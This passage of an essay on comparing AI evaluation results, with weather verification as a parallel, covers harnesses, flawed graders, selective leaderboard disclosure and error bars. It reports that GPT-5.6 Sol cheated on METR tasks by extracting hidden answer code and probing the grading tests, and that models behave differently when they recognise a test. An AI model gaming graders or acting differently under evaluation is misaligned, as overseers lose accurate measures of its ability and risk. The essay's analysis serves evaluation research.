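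### From a task to a percentage

The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and publishes nearly every detail of its procedure. The hardest part, Tier 4, has 43 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a score comes about as follows:

1. The tester chooses a model version and its settings, such as how much the model should reason before it answers.
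2. A harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and limits through which the model takes the test, sends it a problem with instructions. Epoch's harness lets the model run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time.
3. The model works until it submits an answer or reaches the limit of one million tokens, which are short pieces of text. At 660,000 tokens the harness forces it to answer in its next message.
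4. A grader compares the answer with the stored solution and gives 1 point or 0.
5. The tester averages the points over all the problems.

Epoch keeps 41 of the 43 problems private and normally reports scores on those, so one problem is worth 2.4 percentage points.

Each of these parts has a rough counterpart in weather verification:

| AI evaluation | Weather counterpart | Where the match is loose |
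|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The model version in use on a given date | A developer may offer one model at six levels of reasoning |
| Task set | Variables, areas and days | The weather supplies new cases every day, while a task set may stay the same for years |
| Harness | The analysis a forecast starts from; the method of moving it to the common grid | A harness also affects what the model does during the test |
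| Compute allowance | Grid spacing and computer time | A forecast has to be ready before the weather arrives, but a test has no natural deadline |
| Grader | Analysis or radiosondes | An AI model can sometimes tamper with the grader |
| Repeated attempts | Ensemble | Ensemble scores use every member, while some AI scores count only the best attempt |
| Averaging | Monthly average | Nobody chooses the days in a month, but somebody chose the tasks |

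Allowing a system several attempts at each task can nearly double its score. *SWE-agent* (2024), a paper on a system that lets a language model edit software, reports six runs of the same system on the same tasks. The system solved 17.94 per cent of the tasks in an average run, but 32.67 per cent in at least one of the six runs. The higher figure is meaningful for a user who can check which attempt works, but it is misleading to compare it with another system's score for a single attempt.

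### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs it. In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
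|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. A model can carry forward only the notes it writes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long conversations to shorten them, which OpenAI calls compaction. Astra scored 34 points higher with these features at the lowest reasoning setting than without them at the highest.

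OpenAI had argued for such settings in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI recommends that testers use both features because it trains its models with them and uses them in its products.

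This recommendation benefits OpenAI, but it is reasonable for someone deciding whether to buy the product. It works less well for comparing companies, because each would bring its own software and the score would measure the model and software together. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness for such comparisons. Still, applying the same rules to every model can affect some more than others. A model that learned to rely on its saved reasoning probably loses more in the Standard harness than one that never had it, much as one interpolation rule hurt the Canadian weather model more after its grid became finer.

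ARC Prize labels the two results separately, but other accounts soon dropped the labels. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9 per cent. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports then compared this figure with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits its own launch coverage did the same. The score rose about eightfold from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness, but the mixed comparison makes the rise look thirteenfold.

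The unit also causes confusion, because the percentage depends on how many moves a player needs compared with a human baseline, as well as on whether the player solves the games. ARC Prize can therefore be right that humans can solve all the games even if, as OpenAI estimates, the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public ones. For the same reason, Astra's 62.7 per cent doesn't mean that people are 37 points ahead.

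### Counting a cheat as a failure, a success or neither

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reports a "time horizon" instead of a percentage. It takes software tasks that range from minutes to many hours of work for a skilled person, and estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same data:

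| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it.

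An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose ten tasks would each take a person 20 hours, and a model solves three legitimately, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheats count as failures, 50 per cent if METR leaves them out (three out of six), and 70 per cent if they count as successes. The time horizon is therefore below, about or above 20 hours, respectively.

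None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the work, but it might have succeeded honestly if it had tried, so counting every cheat as a failure may understate its ability. Counting cheats as successes measures the ability to beat the grader. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

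Results would still not be comparable if every tester counted cheats by the same rule. An undetected cheat counts as a success, so the result depends on how hard the tester looks. METR also believes that the prompts and the wording of a task influence how often a model cheats. In its own harness, METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested. A comparison between Sol and an earlier model that cheats less therefore reflects differences in both ability and tendency to cheat.

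Weather forecasting has no close equivalent to a model seeing the test answers in advance, because the observations used to score a forecast don't exist when it is issued. The nearest case is a centre scoring forecasts against its own analysis, which its forecasting model influences.

### Graders that reject correct work

Many coding benchmarks use real bugs from public software projects. In SWE-bench, the model receives a description of a bug and the code as it was before a programmer fixed it. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. The first set failed on the old code and should now pass, and the second checks that the repair hasn't broken anything else. The repair has to pass every test in both sets.

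OpenAI published a cleaned-up selection of 500 problems, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024, after three experts had checked each one. In February 2026 it stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent:

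- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded details that the description didn't mention. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair with a different function name fails.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a repair of three.
- The other 5.1 per cent had various other problems.

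These shares apply only to problems that a strong model found hard. The audit found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9. Most of the gap between that score and 100 per cent would then come from flawed tests. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong answers, because it left out the problems that o3 solved reliably.

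#### Problems that models had already seen

Some models could pass the flawed problems because they had seen the answers. The projects in SWE-bench are public, and AI developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them included a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't mention, and correctly identified it as part of a later version of the software.

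To look for more such cases, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three models could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's identification number alone.

This is good evidence of exposure. It doesn't show how many points each model gained from that exposure, and OpenAI gives no such figure. If every model had gained the same amount, the ranking would still be usable, but companies train on different data at different times.

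#### The replacement had similar flaws

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from other authors, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of all 731 public tasks, in which an automated filter flagged 286 as suspect. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of these broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. A second review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts could be too low.

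Besides strict tests and vague descriptions, the reviewers found misleading descriptions and tests that checked too little. Lax tests raise scores by letting incomplete repairs pass, while the other flaws mostly lower them, so no simple correction can make an old score fair.

The best model had passed 587 tasks, or 80.3 per cent. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks were free of flaws, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 that were broken in some other way. It may have guessed the hidden requirements from the surrounding code or found the answers elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models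 copied fixes from the projects' histories.

### A benchmark that changed between scores

Mathematics problems with a single correct answer should be easier to grade, but FrontierMath had errors too. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review with AI assistance had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the flags, and on 12 June Epoch released a second version:

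| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Epoch had to correct or remove 147 of the 350 problems (42 per cent). Removing problems can raise a model's score even if its answers don't change. For example, a model that solved 20 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems scored 40 per cent. If the seven problems that Epoch removed were among its failures, it now scores 20 out of 43, or 47 per cent. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's second-hand summary of Epoch's posts, says that scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar. If so, the errors distorted comparisons over time more than comparisons between models.

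Epoch had also changed the procedure before the second version, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists the changes. In November 2025 Epoch raised the token limit tenfold because more and more models were running out of tokens, then retested a selection of recent, strong models. Scores for earlier models that it did not retest still come from runs with the lower limit. In January 2026 Epoch found that a grader had rejected correct answers to one Tier 4 problem. It regraded the stored answers and gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and four versions or settings of GPT-5.2.

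Technical failures are another source of error. Testers usually reach a company's model over the internet, and requests sometimes fail. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, requests failed on 8 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch generally marked these problems wrong. Grok 4 scored 2 per cent, or one problem. Solving all eight as well would have raised its score to 19 per cent. The true figure was probably much closer to 2, but a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell how many problems were marked wrong because of technical failures.

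OpenAI's FrontierMath scores for its o3 models differed from Epoch's. Epoch says the scores may have differed because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing, or tested on a different selection of problems (180 compared with Epoch's 290). Without OpenAI's full settings, nobody outside the company can say how much each factor contributed. Epoch discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

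### Choosing which results to publish

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a score for each model. The scores work in a similar way to chess ratings, where a 100-point lead over an opponent means winning about 64 per cent of contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this leaderboard in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the best-known study of selective disclosure in AI testing. They combined records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025, and found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model under false names and published a score only for the version they chose. Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. They found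 none from academic laboratories.

A company that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score gains from luck, even when all the versions are equally good. If random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 10 equally good versions will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. The gain is larger if the versions differ in quality.

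Singh and colleagues tested this on the leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of a small model without telling LMArena, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The team also used a simulation to estimate the gain from choosing the best of many versions. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, which can't both be right for the same simulation.

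LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects most of this. It makes four main points:

- The simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, and the researchers chose that number arbitrarily. LMArena puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.
- The effect disappears as new votes come in after the release.
- The confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise.
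- Any company may test as many versions as LMArena has capacity for, under a policy that has been public since March 2024.

LMArena is right about the simulation, and the 17-point gap does look like noise. But a company that can choose between noisy scores benefits from such gaps until enough new votes arrive. New votes also don't remove the advantage of choosing a version that Arena's visitors really prefer. LMArena considers this a good thing because it helps companies find their best models. It is less helpful to readers who take the score as a measure of general ability, because a version can win votes through its style or length.

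Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product, so both sides have something at stake. The dispute changed the rules only a little. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena still lets companies test several unreleased versions of a model and receive the results privately (LMArena, 2025). If a company then releases one of them, LMArena marks that version's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

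A weather centre can't do the same in the exchange, because it would have to submit 27 sets of forecasts for April and withdraw 26 of them in May. It can still choose which of its official scores to put in a press release. AI developers can do both, and they can also choose which benchmarks to run.

Even independent testers may need a developer's permission to publish their results. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve its post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. For this reason, METR says, the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

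### Missing error bars

A benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks that a model might face, so its score has a sampling error. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, the 95 per cent margin is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 80 per cent on 100 tasks, the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100 is 0.04. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8 points, so the interval runs from 72 to 88 per cent. With 500 tasks, the margin would be 3.5 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take more than 6,000 tasks, far more than most hard benchmarks have.

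Many published comparisons involve gaps smaller than these margins. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the statistics that testers need to judge such gaps. One of the most useful methods is to compare two models task by task, just as a lead centre should compare two weather centres day by day. Suppose that model A solves 80 of 100 tasks and model B solves 84. If we treat the scores as separate samples, the margin for the 4-point difference is about 11 points. If B solved six tasks that A failed, A solved two that B failed, and they agreed on the other 92, comparing them task by task reduces the margin to about 5.5 points. The difference could still be due to chance. Readers can do this calculation only if the testers publish results for each task.

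The simple formula can also make a score look too precise. Suppose a tester runs the same 100 tasks ten times and treats the results as 1,000 independent tasks. The margin for a score of 80 per cent shrinks from 8 points to 2.5. But if the model gives the same answers every time, the extra runs add no information and the margin should still be 8 points. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for calculating confidence intervals, cites Miller's finding that standard errors can more than triple when the tester groups related results. WMO's three-day blocks deal with a similar problem in weather scores.

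A second kind of noise arises because models don't always give the same answers. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Even at the setting meant to make a model choose its most likely output every time, the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points. They concluded that reported improvements of 2 or 3 points may be noise. The six SWE-agent runs were steadier, with scores from 17.3 to 18.7 per cent, so the size of this noise depends on the system and the tasks.

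The ARC-AGI-3 results show how hard it is to interpret a score without repeated runs. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 per cent with no reasoning but only 17.5 per cent with low reasoning. A little reasoning may have made it worse at the games, or one of the two runs may have been unusual. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than average over several, and cost is an obvious reason. ARC Prize sets a limit of $10,000 per run, yet the Astra results in the table cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each.

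Even a correctly calculated interval covers only the sources of error included in the calculation. When cheats are counted as failures, METR's 95 per cent interval for Sol runs from 5 to 40 hours. METR's other two estimates, 71 hours and over 270 hours, both lie outside that interval.

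## What an exchange of AI evaluation results could copy, and what it could not

Several groups are trying to make AI evaluation results easier to compare, but as of October 2026 none of the main ones ran a monthly exchange like the weather centres'. AI testers are roughly where the weather centres were in the early 1980s, with occasional joint comparisons and a lot of written advice. Unlike the weather centres then, they have a public archive that accepts results from anyone.

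### What exists by late 2026

Government institutes that test AI models formed an international network in November 2024. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Singapore. After a meeting in San Diego, the network dropped "safety" from its name and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

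The members have run three joint exercises, in which several institutes test models together and compare their methods. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes another, which South Korea and Singapore ran on their own. (AISI stands for AI Safety Institute, or in Britain AI Security Institute, and an agent is a model that uses tools and works in steps.) Each exercise used different models and tests, so the results can't show progress over time. In the last two network exercises, the institutes also withheld which model got which score, which fits their aim of improving methods rather than ranking models.

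NIST, the American standards agency, has drafted voluntary guidance on benchmark tests and took comments on it until 31 March 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July the network finished its own guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It covers which settings to record and how to number the versions of a test, but not how to interpret results or most of the problems specific to testing agents. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Neither the draft nor the guide gives evaluators a place to send their results.

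The written requirements in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI go further. NAAIMES notes that the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects the ability in question and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (other people can repeat the result). The code binds only companies that sign it, and they report mainly to the EU's AI Office, not to the public.

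*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for company reports on tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. A reader gives each report 1, 0.5 or 0 points on each criterion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, all published before the checklist. A company earns points for clear reporting, so it could score well by describing a weak test thoroughly.

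The nearest thing to a lead centre's database is Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public archive from the EvalEval coalition, a research group. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues report in *Every Eval Ever* (2026) that by May the archive held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. There are about 50 million possible pairs of model and benchmark, so the archive covers well under 1 per cent of them, and two models picked at random will often have no benchmark in common. WMO avoids this problem by making every centre score the same fields.

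MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes AILuminate, a set of prompts that test whether a chatbot will help with crimes, privacy violations and similar harms. It also runs MLPerf, which measures how fast computers train and run AI models. MLPerf is probably the closest parallel to the weather exchange among commercial rivals, because companies submit results in regular rounds under common rules and review one another's submissions before publication, although speed is much easier to define than ability or safety.

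In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic and about the same access as its own risk teams, though they can't see customer data or the model's architecture. OpenAI was still finalising its contracts in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Such evaluators can learn things about a company that no benchmark measures, but their findings won't necessarily be comparable with those of another evaluator at another company.

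| Scheme | Who computes | Who checks | What becomes public | Does it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint exercises | Member institutes | The other members | Methods; results, mostly without model names | Three so far, with different tests |
| NIST draft and NAAIMES guide | Whoever follows them | Nobody in particular | The guidance | No rounds of results |
| EU code | The company or an evaluator it engages | The EU's AI Office | Less than the AI Office receives | With new models |
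| STREAM | The company | Anyone who grades its report | The company's report | No fixed rounds |
| Every Eval Ever | The original tester | Software checks the format | Everything in the archive | Continuous |
| MLPerf | The company | The other companies | Results under common rules | Regular rounds |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluator | The company can demand redactions | Findings minus redactions | Continuous, on terms still under negotiation |

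### How much the settings changed the results

In the network's pilot exercise in autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. They used GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason in writing, yet their scores differed by more than 5 percentage points.

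The institutes then compared their code and transcripts. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) traces the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and to limits on its length. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American score of 96.4, while the British score was 94.8. More than 60 per cent of the mistakes in Singapore's first run had therefore come from the test setup rather than the model.

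The three institutes also ran SQuAD2.0, a reading test, and deliberately wrote different prompts for it. The British institute gave basic instructions and got a score of 73.3. The American one let the model reason first, spent more time improving its instructions, and got 82.7. Both scores are correct, but the first is a better guide for someone who asks a plain question, and the second is better for a company that will spend weeks on its prompts.

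The next exercise covered safety in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, partly from AILuminate, and had both people and a language model grade the answers. The human grades were not a perfect reference either, because annotators sometimes changed their judgment when they saw the same prompt again. An exchange that relies on human graders would have to report how often their grades agree, just as a weather centre has to worry about errors in its analysis.

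In the agent exercise, the institutes changed one setting at a time. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two models, E and F, on hacking puzzles from the Cybench and Intercode benchmarks. The agents normally got ten attempts per puzzle and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More randomness in the model's choice of words (temperature from 0.55 to 1.15) | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39 per cent; Model F's changed little |
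| Token limit doubled | Almost no additional successes |
| Python tool removed | Slightly lower scores; on Intercode, token use rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F |
| Extra instructions to reason step by step | Somewhat lower scores on Intercode, but no clear effect in the statistical analysis |
| Ten attempts instead of five | Little further reduction in uncertainty |

(The summary of the exercise names Model F as the one that suffered at high temperature, but the detailed results consistently point to Model E.)

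Most of these changes had less effect than the pilot's accidental difference in software, possibly in part because the institutes started the agent exercise from a common setup, which removed the worst differences in advance. They also tested only two models and had wide confidence intervals, so they could have missed moderate effects. A change can also have a large effect that doesn't show up in the score. Without the Python tool, the agents often found a way around the problem, but used many times the resources.

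Faults in the test itself also affected results. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle referred to a file as `encrypt.txt` when its real name was `encrypt.py`, and four of ten attempts failed because of this error. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13 per cent of Model E's failures and 40 per cent of Model F's. The puzzles could still be solved in other ways, so it is unclear how much the faults lowered the scores.

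Automatic grading was the weakest part. In a separate set of tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two language models acted as graders. One disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. They were usually too lenient, although both were stricter than the humans in Mandarin. With this much disagreement, a difference of a few points between the scores of two tested models is very weak evidence that one is better.

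### What could carry over

The exercises suggest that testers should agree on grading first. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators always use the same graders and criteria to compare models, but lets prompts and settings vary with the purpose of the test. WMO similarly standardises scoring but not the weather models.

The rules need version numbers, because some test items turn out to be wrong and need fixing. NAAIMES suggests a scheme in which a change from 1.0.0 to 2.0.0 marks a major redesign and a change to 1.0.1 marks a bug fix. Readers can't tell from the version number how much a change moved the scores, so the tester also has to run some older models on the new version, much as the weather centres planned to send scores in both formats for a while. Models that anyone can download are the best choice, since companies eventually withdraw the others.

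#### A common baseline

For a multiple-choice test, the baseline equivalent to climatology is guessing. A model that scores 70 per cent on questions with four options has covered 60 per cent of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, since (70 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 0.6. With ten options, the same score would cover 67 per cent of the distance.

Most hard tests don't have a meaningful guessing rate, so a fixed open model would be a more useful baseline. Every tester would have to run this model first and compare the result with a published value. In the pilot, Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one, while the margin of error on each score was about 1 point. A reference run would have revealed the problem even if only one institute had taken part. It would still miss some problems, because a length limit that is generous for an old model may cut off a newer one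 that reasons for longer.

#### Results for each item

If testers publish which items a model passed, others can remove faulty items, recalculate old scores and compare models task by task. In the agent exercise, each model's Intercode record would be 790 passes or failures, one for each of ten attempts at 79 puzzles. Every Eval Ever already has an optional file for such records. In its report AI 800-3, NIST applied more elaborate statistical models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, and reported that these methods often estimate uncertainty more precisely.

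Testers can publish results for each item of a secret test by identifying the items only by number. But a company that can submit repeatedly could then use the results to work out the correct answers. If each question has four options, this takes at most three tries per question. The collator would have to limit submissions or delay publishing the item results.

#### Declared changes and an archive

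Weather centres must report changes to their models. AI testers would need to report the provider and the date as well as the model's version, because a model can change without a new name. NAAIMES warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one compresses it to save money.

The archive should also keep results that disagree. Batzner and colleagues give the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, for which testers reported both 63.7 and 48.8 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The scores differed because the testers used different harnesses, the software that runs the test. Every Eval Ever keeps both results, and its maintainers add corrections without overwriting the original record.

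#### Somebody to run it

The neutral collator is the hardest part to copy. The government institutes have the expertise, but no power to make companies submit results. Every Eval Ever has contributors from many universities, but also from companies with an interest in the outcome, such as IBM. It stores its data on Hugging Face, which Reuters reported was discussing a role as an outside evaluator with Anthropic. The weather exchange works even though its lead centre competes in it, so complete neutrality isn't essential. It matters more that others can recalculate the scores.

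### New weather, old test questions

Weather provides new test cases every day, but AI test questions can leak into models' training data. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), therefore advises evaluators to keep a large proportion of each test private. It suggests that impartial organisations, such as the network's members, hold the private part. Comparing a model's scores on the public and private parts can then reveal leakage.

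The size of the private part matters for this comparison. Suppose a tester randomly splits 1,000 equally hard questions into a public half and a private half, and a model scores 85 per cent on the public half and 75 per cent on the private half. The 10-point gap has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If only 50 of the questions were private, the margin would be about 12 points, and the same gap could be due to chance.

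NIST has started testing AI models on data that their developers haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes the programme, AITE, which will begin with models that process both images and text. NIST's role is similar to ECMWF's in the wave exchange. But even a secret test can become less reliable with use, because a company could in principle record the questions each time a tester sends them to its servers.

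#### Live forecasting tests

Testers can avoid leakage by asking models about the future. In a live forecasting test, a model gives the probability of an event, such as a country's inflation rate exceeding 3 per cent next month. The tester waits for the outcome and then computes a score, often the Brier score. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, works like this. It keeps adding new questions and compares the models with human forecasters.

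This is the closest AI equivalent to weather verification, and it solves the leakage problem for the outcomes themselves. It has other weaknesses:

- It tests only forecasting. A good score on elections and inflation says little about whether a model can repair software or help somebody attack a computer network.
- The results arrive late. A company may have replaced its model several times before the answer to a one-year question is known.
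- A model with internet access can copy the odds from a betting market. Its score then measures how well it searches.
- Some months are easier to predict than others, so only scores on the same questions are comparable.

AI testers could use an old model as a fixed reference, as ECMWF does with ERA5, to adjust for some months being harder to forecast than others. They would have to give the old model recent news, because otherwise its forecasts would get worse each month as its knowledge aged, and every new model would seem like an improvement.

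An exchange could include a live test as a check on models' other results, but it would still need private test items for most of the abilities people want to know about.

### Models that recognise a test

Measuring the weather doesn't change it, but an AI model may behave differently if it notices that it is being tested. In the agent exercise, one task asked for a fake identity and an application for a US social security number. The agent did it, but described the task as an exercise with a fictional character and warned against misusing such simulations. Seah and colleagues found at least two English cases of this kind for one model and five for the other. They attribute much of this, but not all, to unrealistic tools.

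These counts include only cases where the model mentioned the simulation. NAAIMES points out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that nobody yet has an established way to measure this. It recommends that evaluators report any awareness the model expresses.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 2 per cent of real cases, but in only 0.2 per cent of cases that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of the tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 2, or 0.56 per cent, which is less than a third of the real rate. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the additional test cases would have the same bias. Two models with the same real rate could also get different scores if one is better at recognising tests.

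More realistic tests should reduce the problem, but they are harder to standardise, because a convincing copy of one company's e-mail system may be unfamiliar to an agent that has learned from another's.

### Results that nobody should publish

Publishing the error of a weather forecast is harmless, but publishing a detailed result on biological weapons may not be. To measure whether a model can help with an attack, evaluators may need questions and answers that would help an attacker. ISED Canada proposes giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to the developer. The public would learn how the evaluators built and checked the test, but wouldn't see the dangerous questions or the prompts that got around a model's safeguards.

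Even government institutes may not want to tell each other everything. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the network, withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case. A company and its evaluator also need to keep secrets from each other, because a company that sees the test can train on it, and an evaluator with full access to the model could leak it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' privacy particularly poorly.

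An exchange could handle this by publishing a record with some fields left blank and giving the complete record to trusted bodies. But readers of the public record would have to take more on trust than readers of the weather scores do. For the most dangerous abilities, even publishing the scores could be risky, because an attacker could use a ranking to choose a model.

### Why AI companies have less reason to take part

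AI companies don't depend on one another's data as weather centres do. A company that joined an exchange would risk having its customers and investors see it rank low, and it could no longer choose the test that made it look best.

Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded outside evaluators could publish, because the companies worried about exposing trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible during the negotiations. It can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need approval to publish.

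Money is also a problem. Anthropic pays Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. At OpenAI, two of three employees who lost their jobs in October said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC.

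There are two reasons for some optimism. MLPerf shows that commercial rivals will accept common rules, at least for measuring computer speed, where buyers of expensive hardware want comparable numbers. Large buyers of AI models, including governments, could ask for the same. The companies also share an interest in finding broken test items. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks helped everyone who used those benchmarks. If several companies' models failed the same item in an exchange, the companies would know where to look for a fault.

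### Standardise now, or wait?

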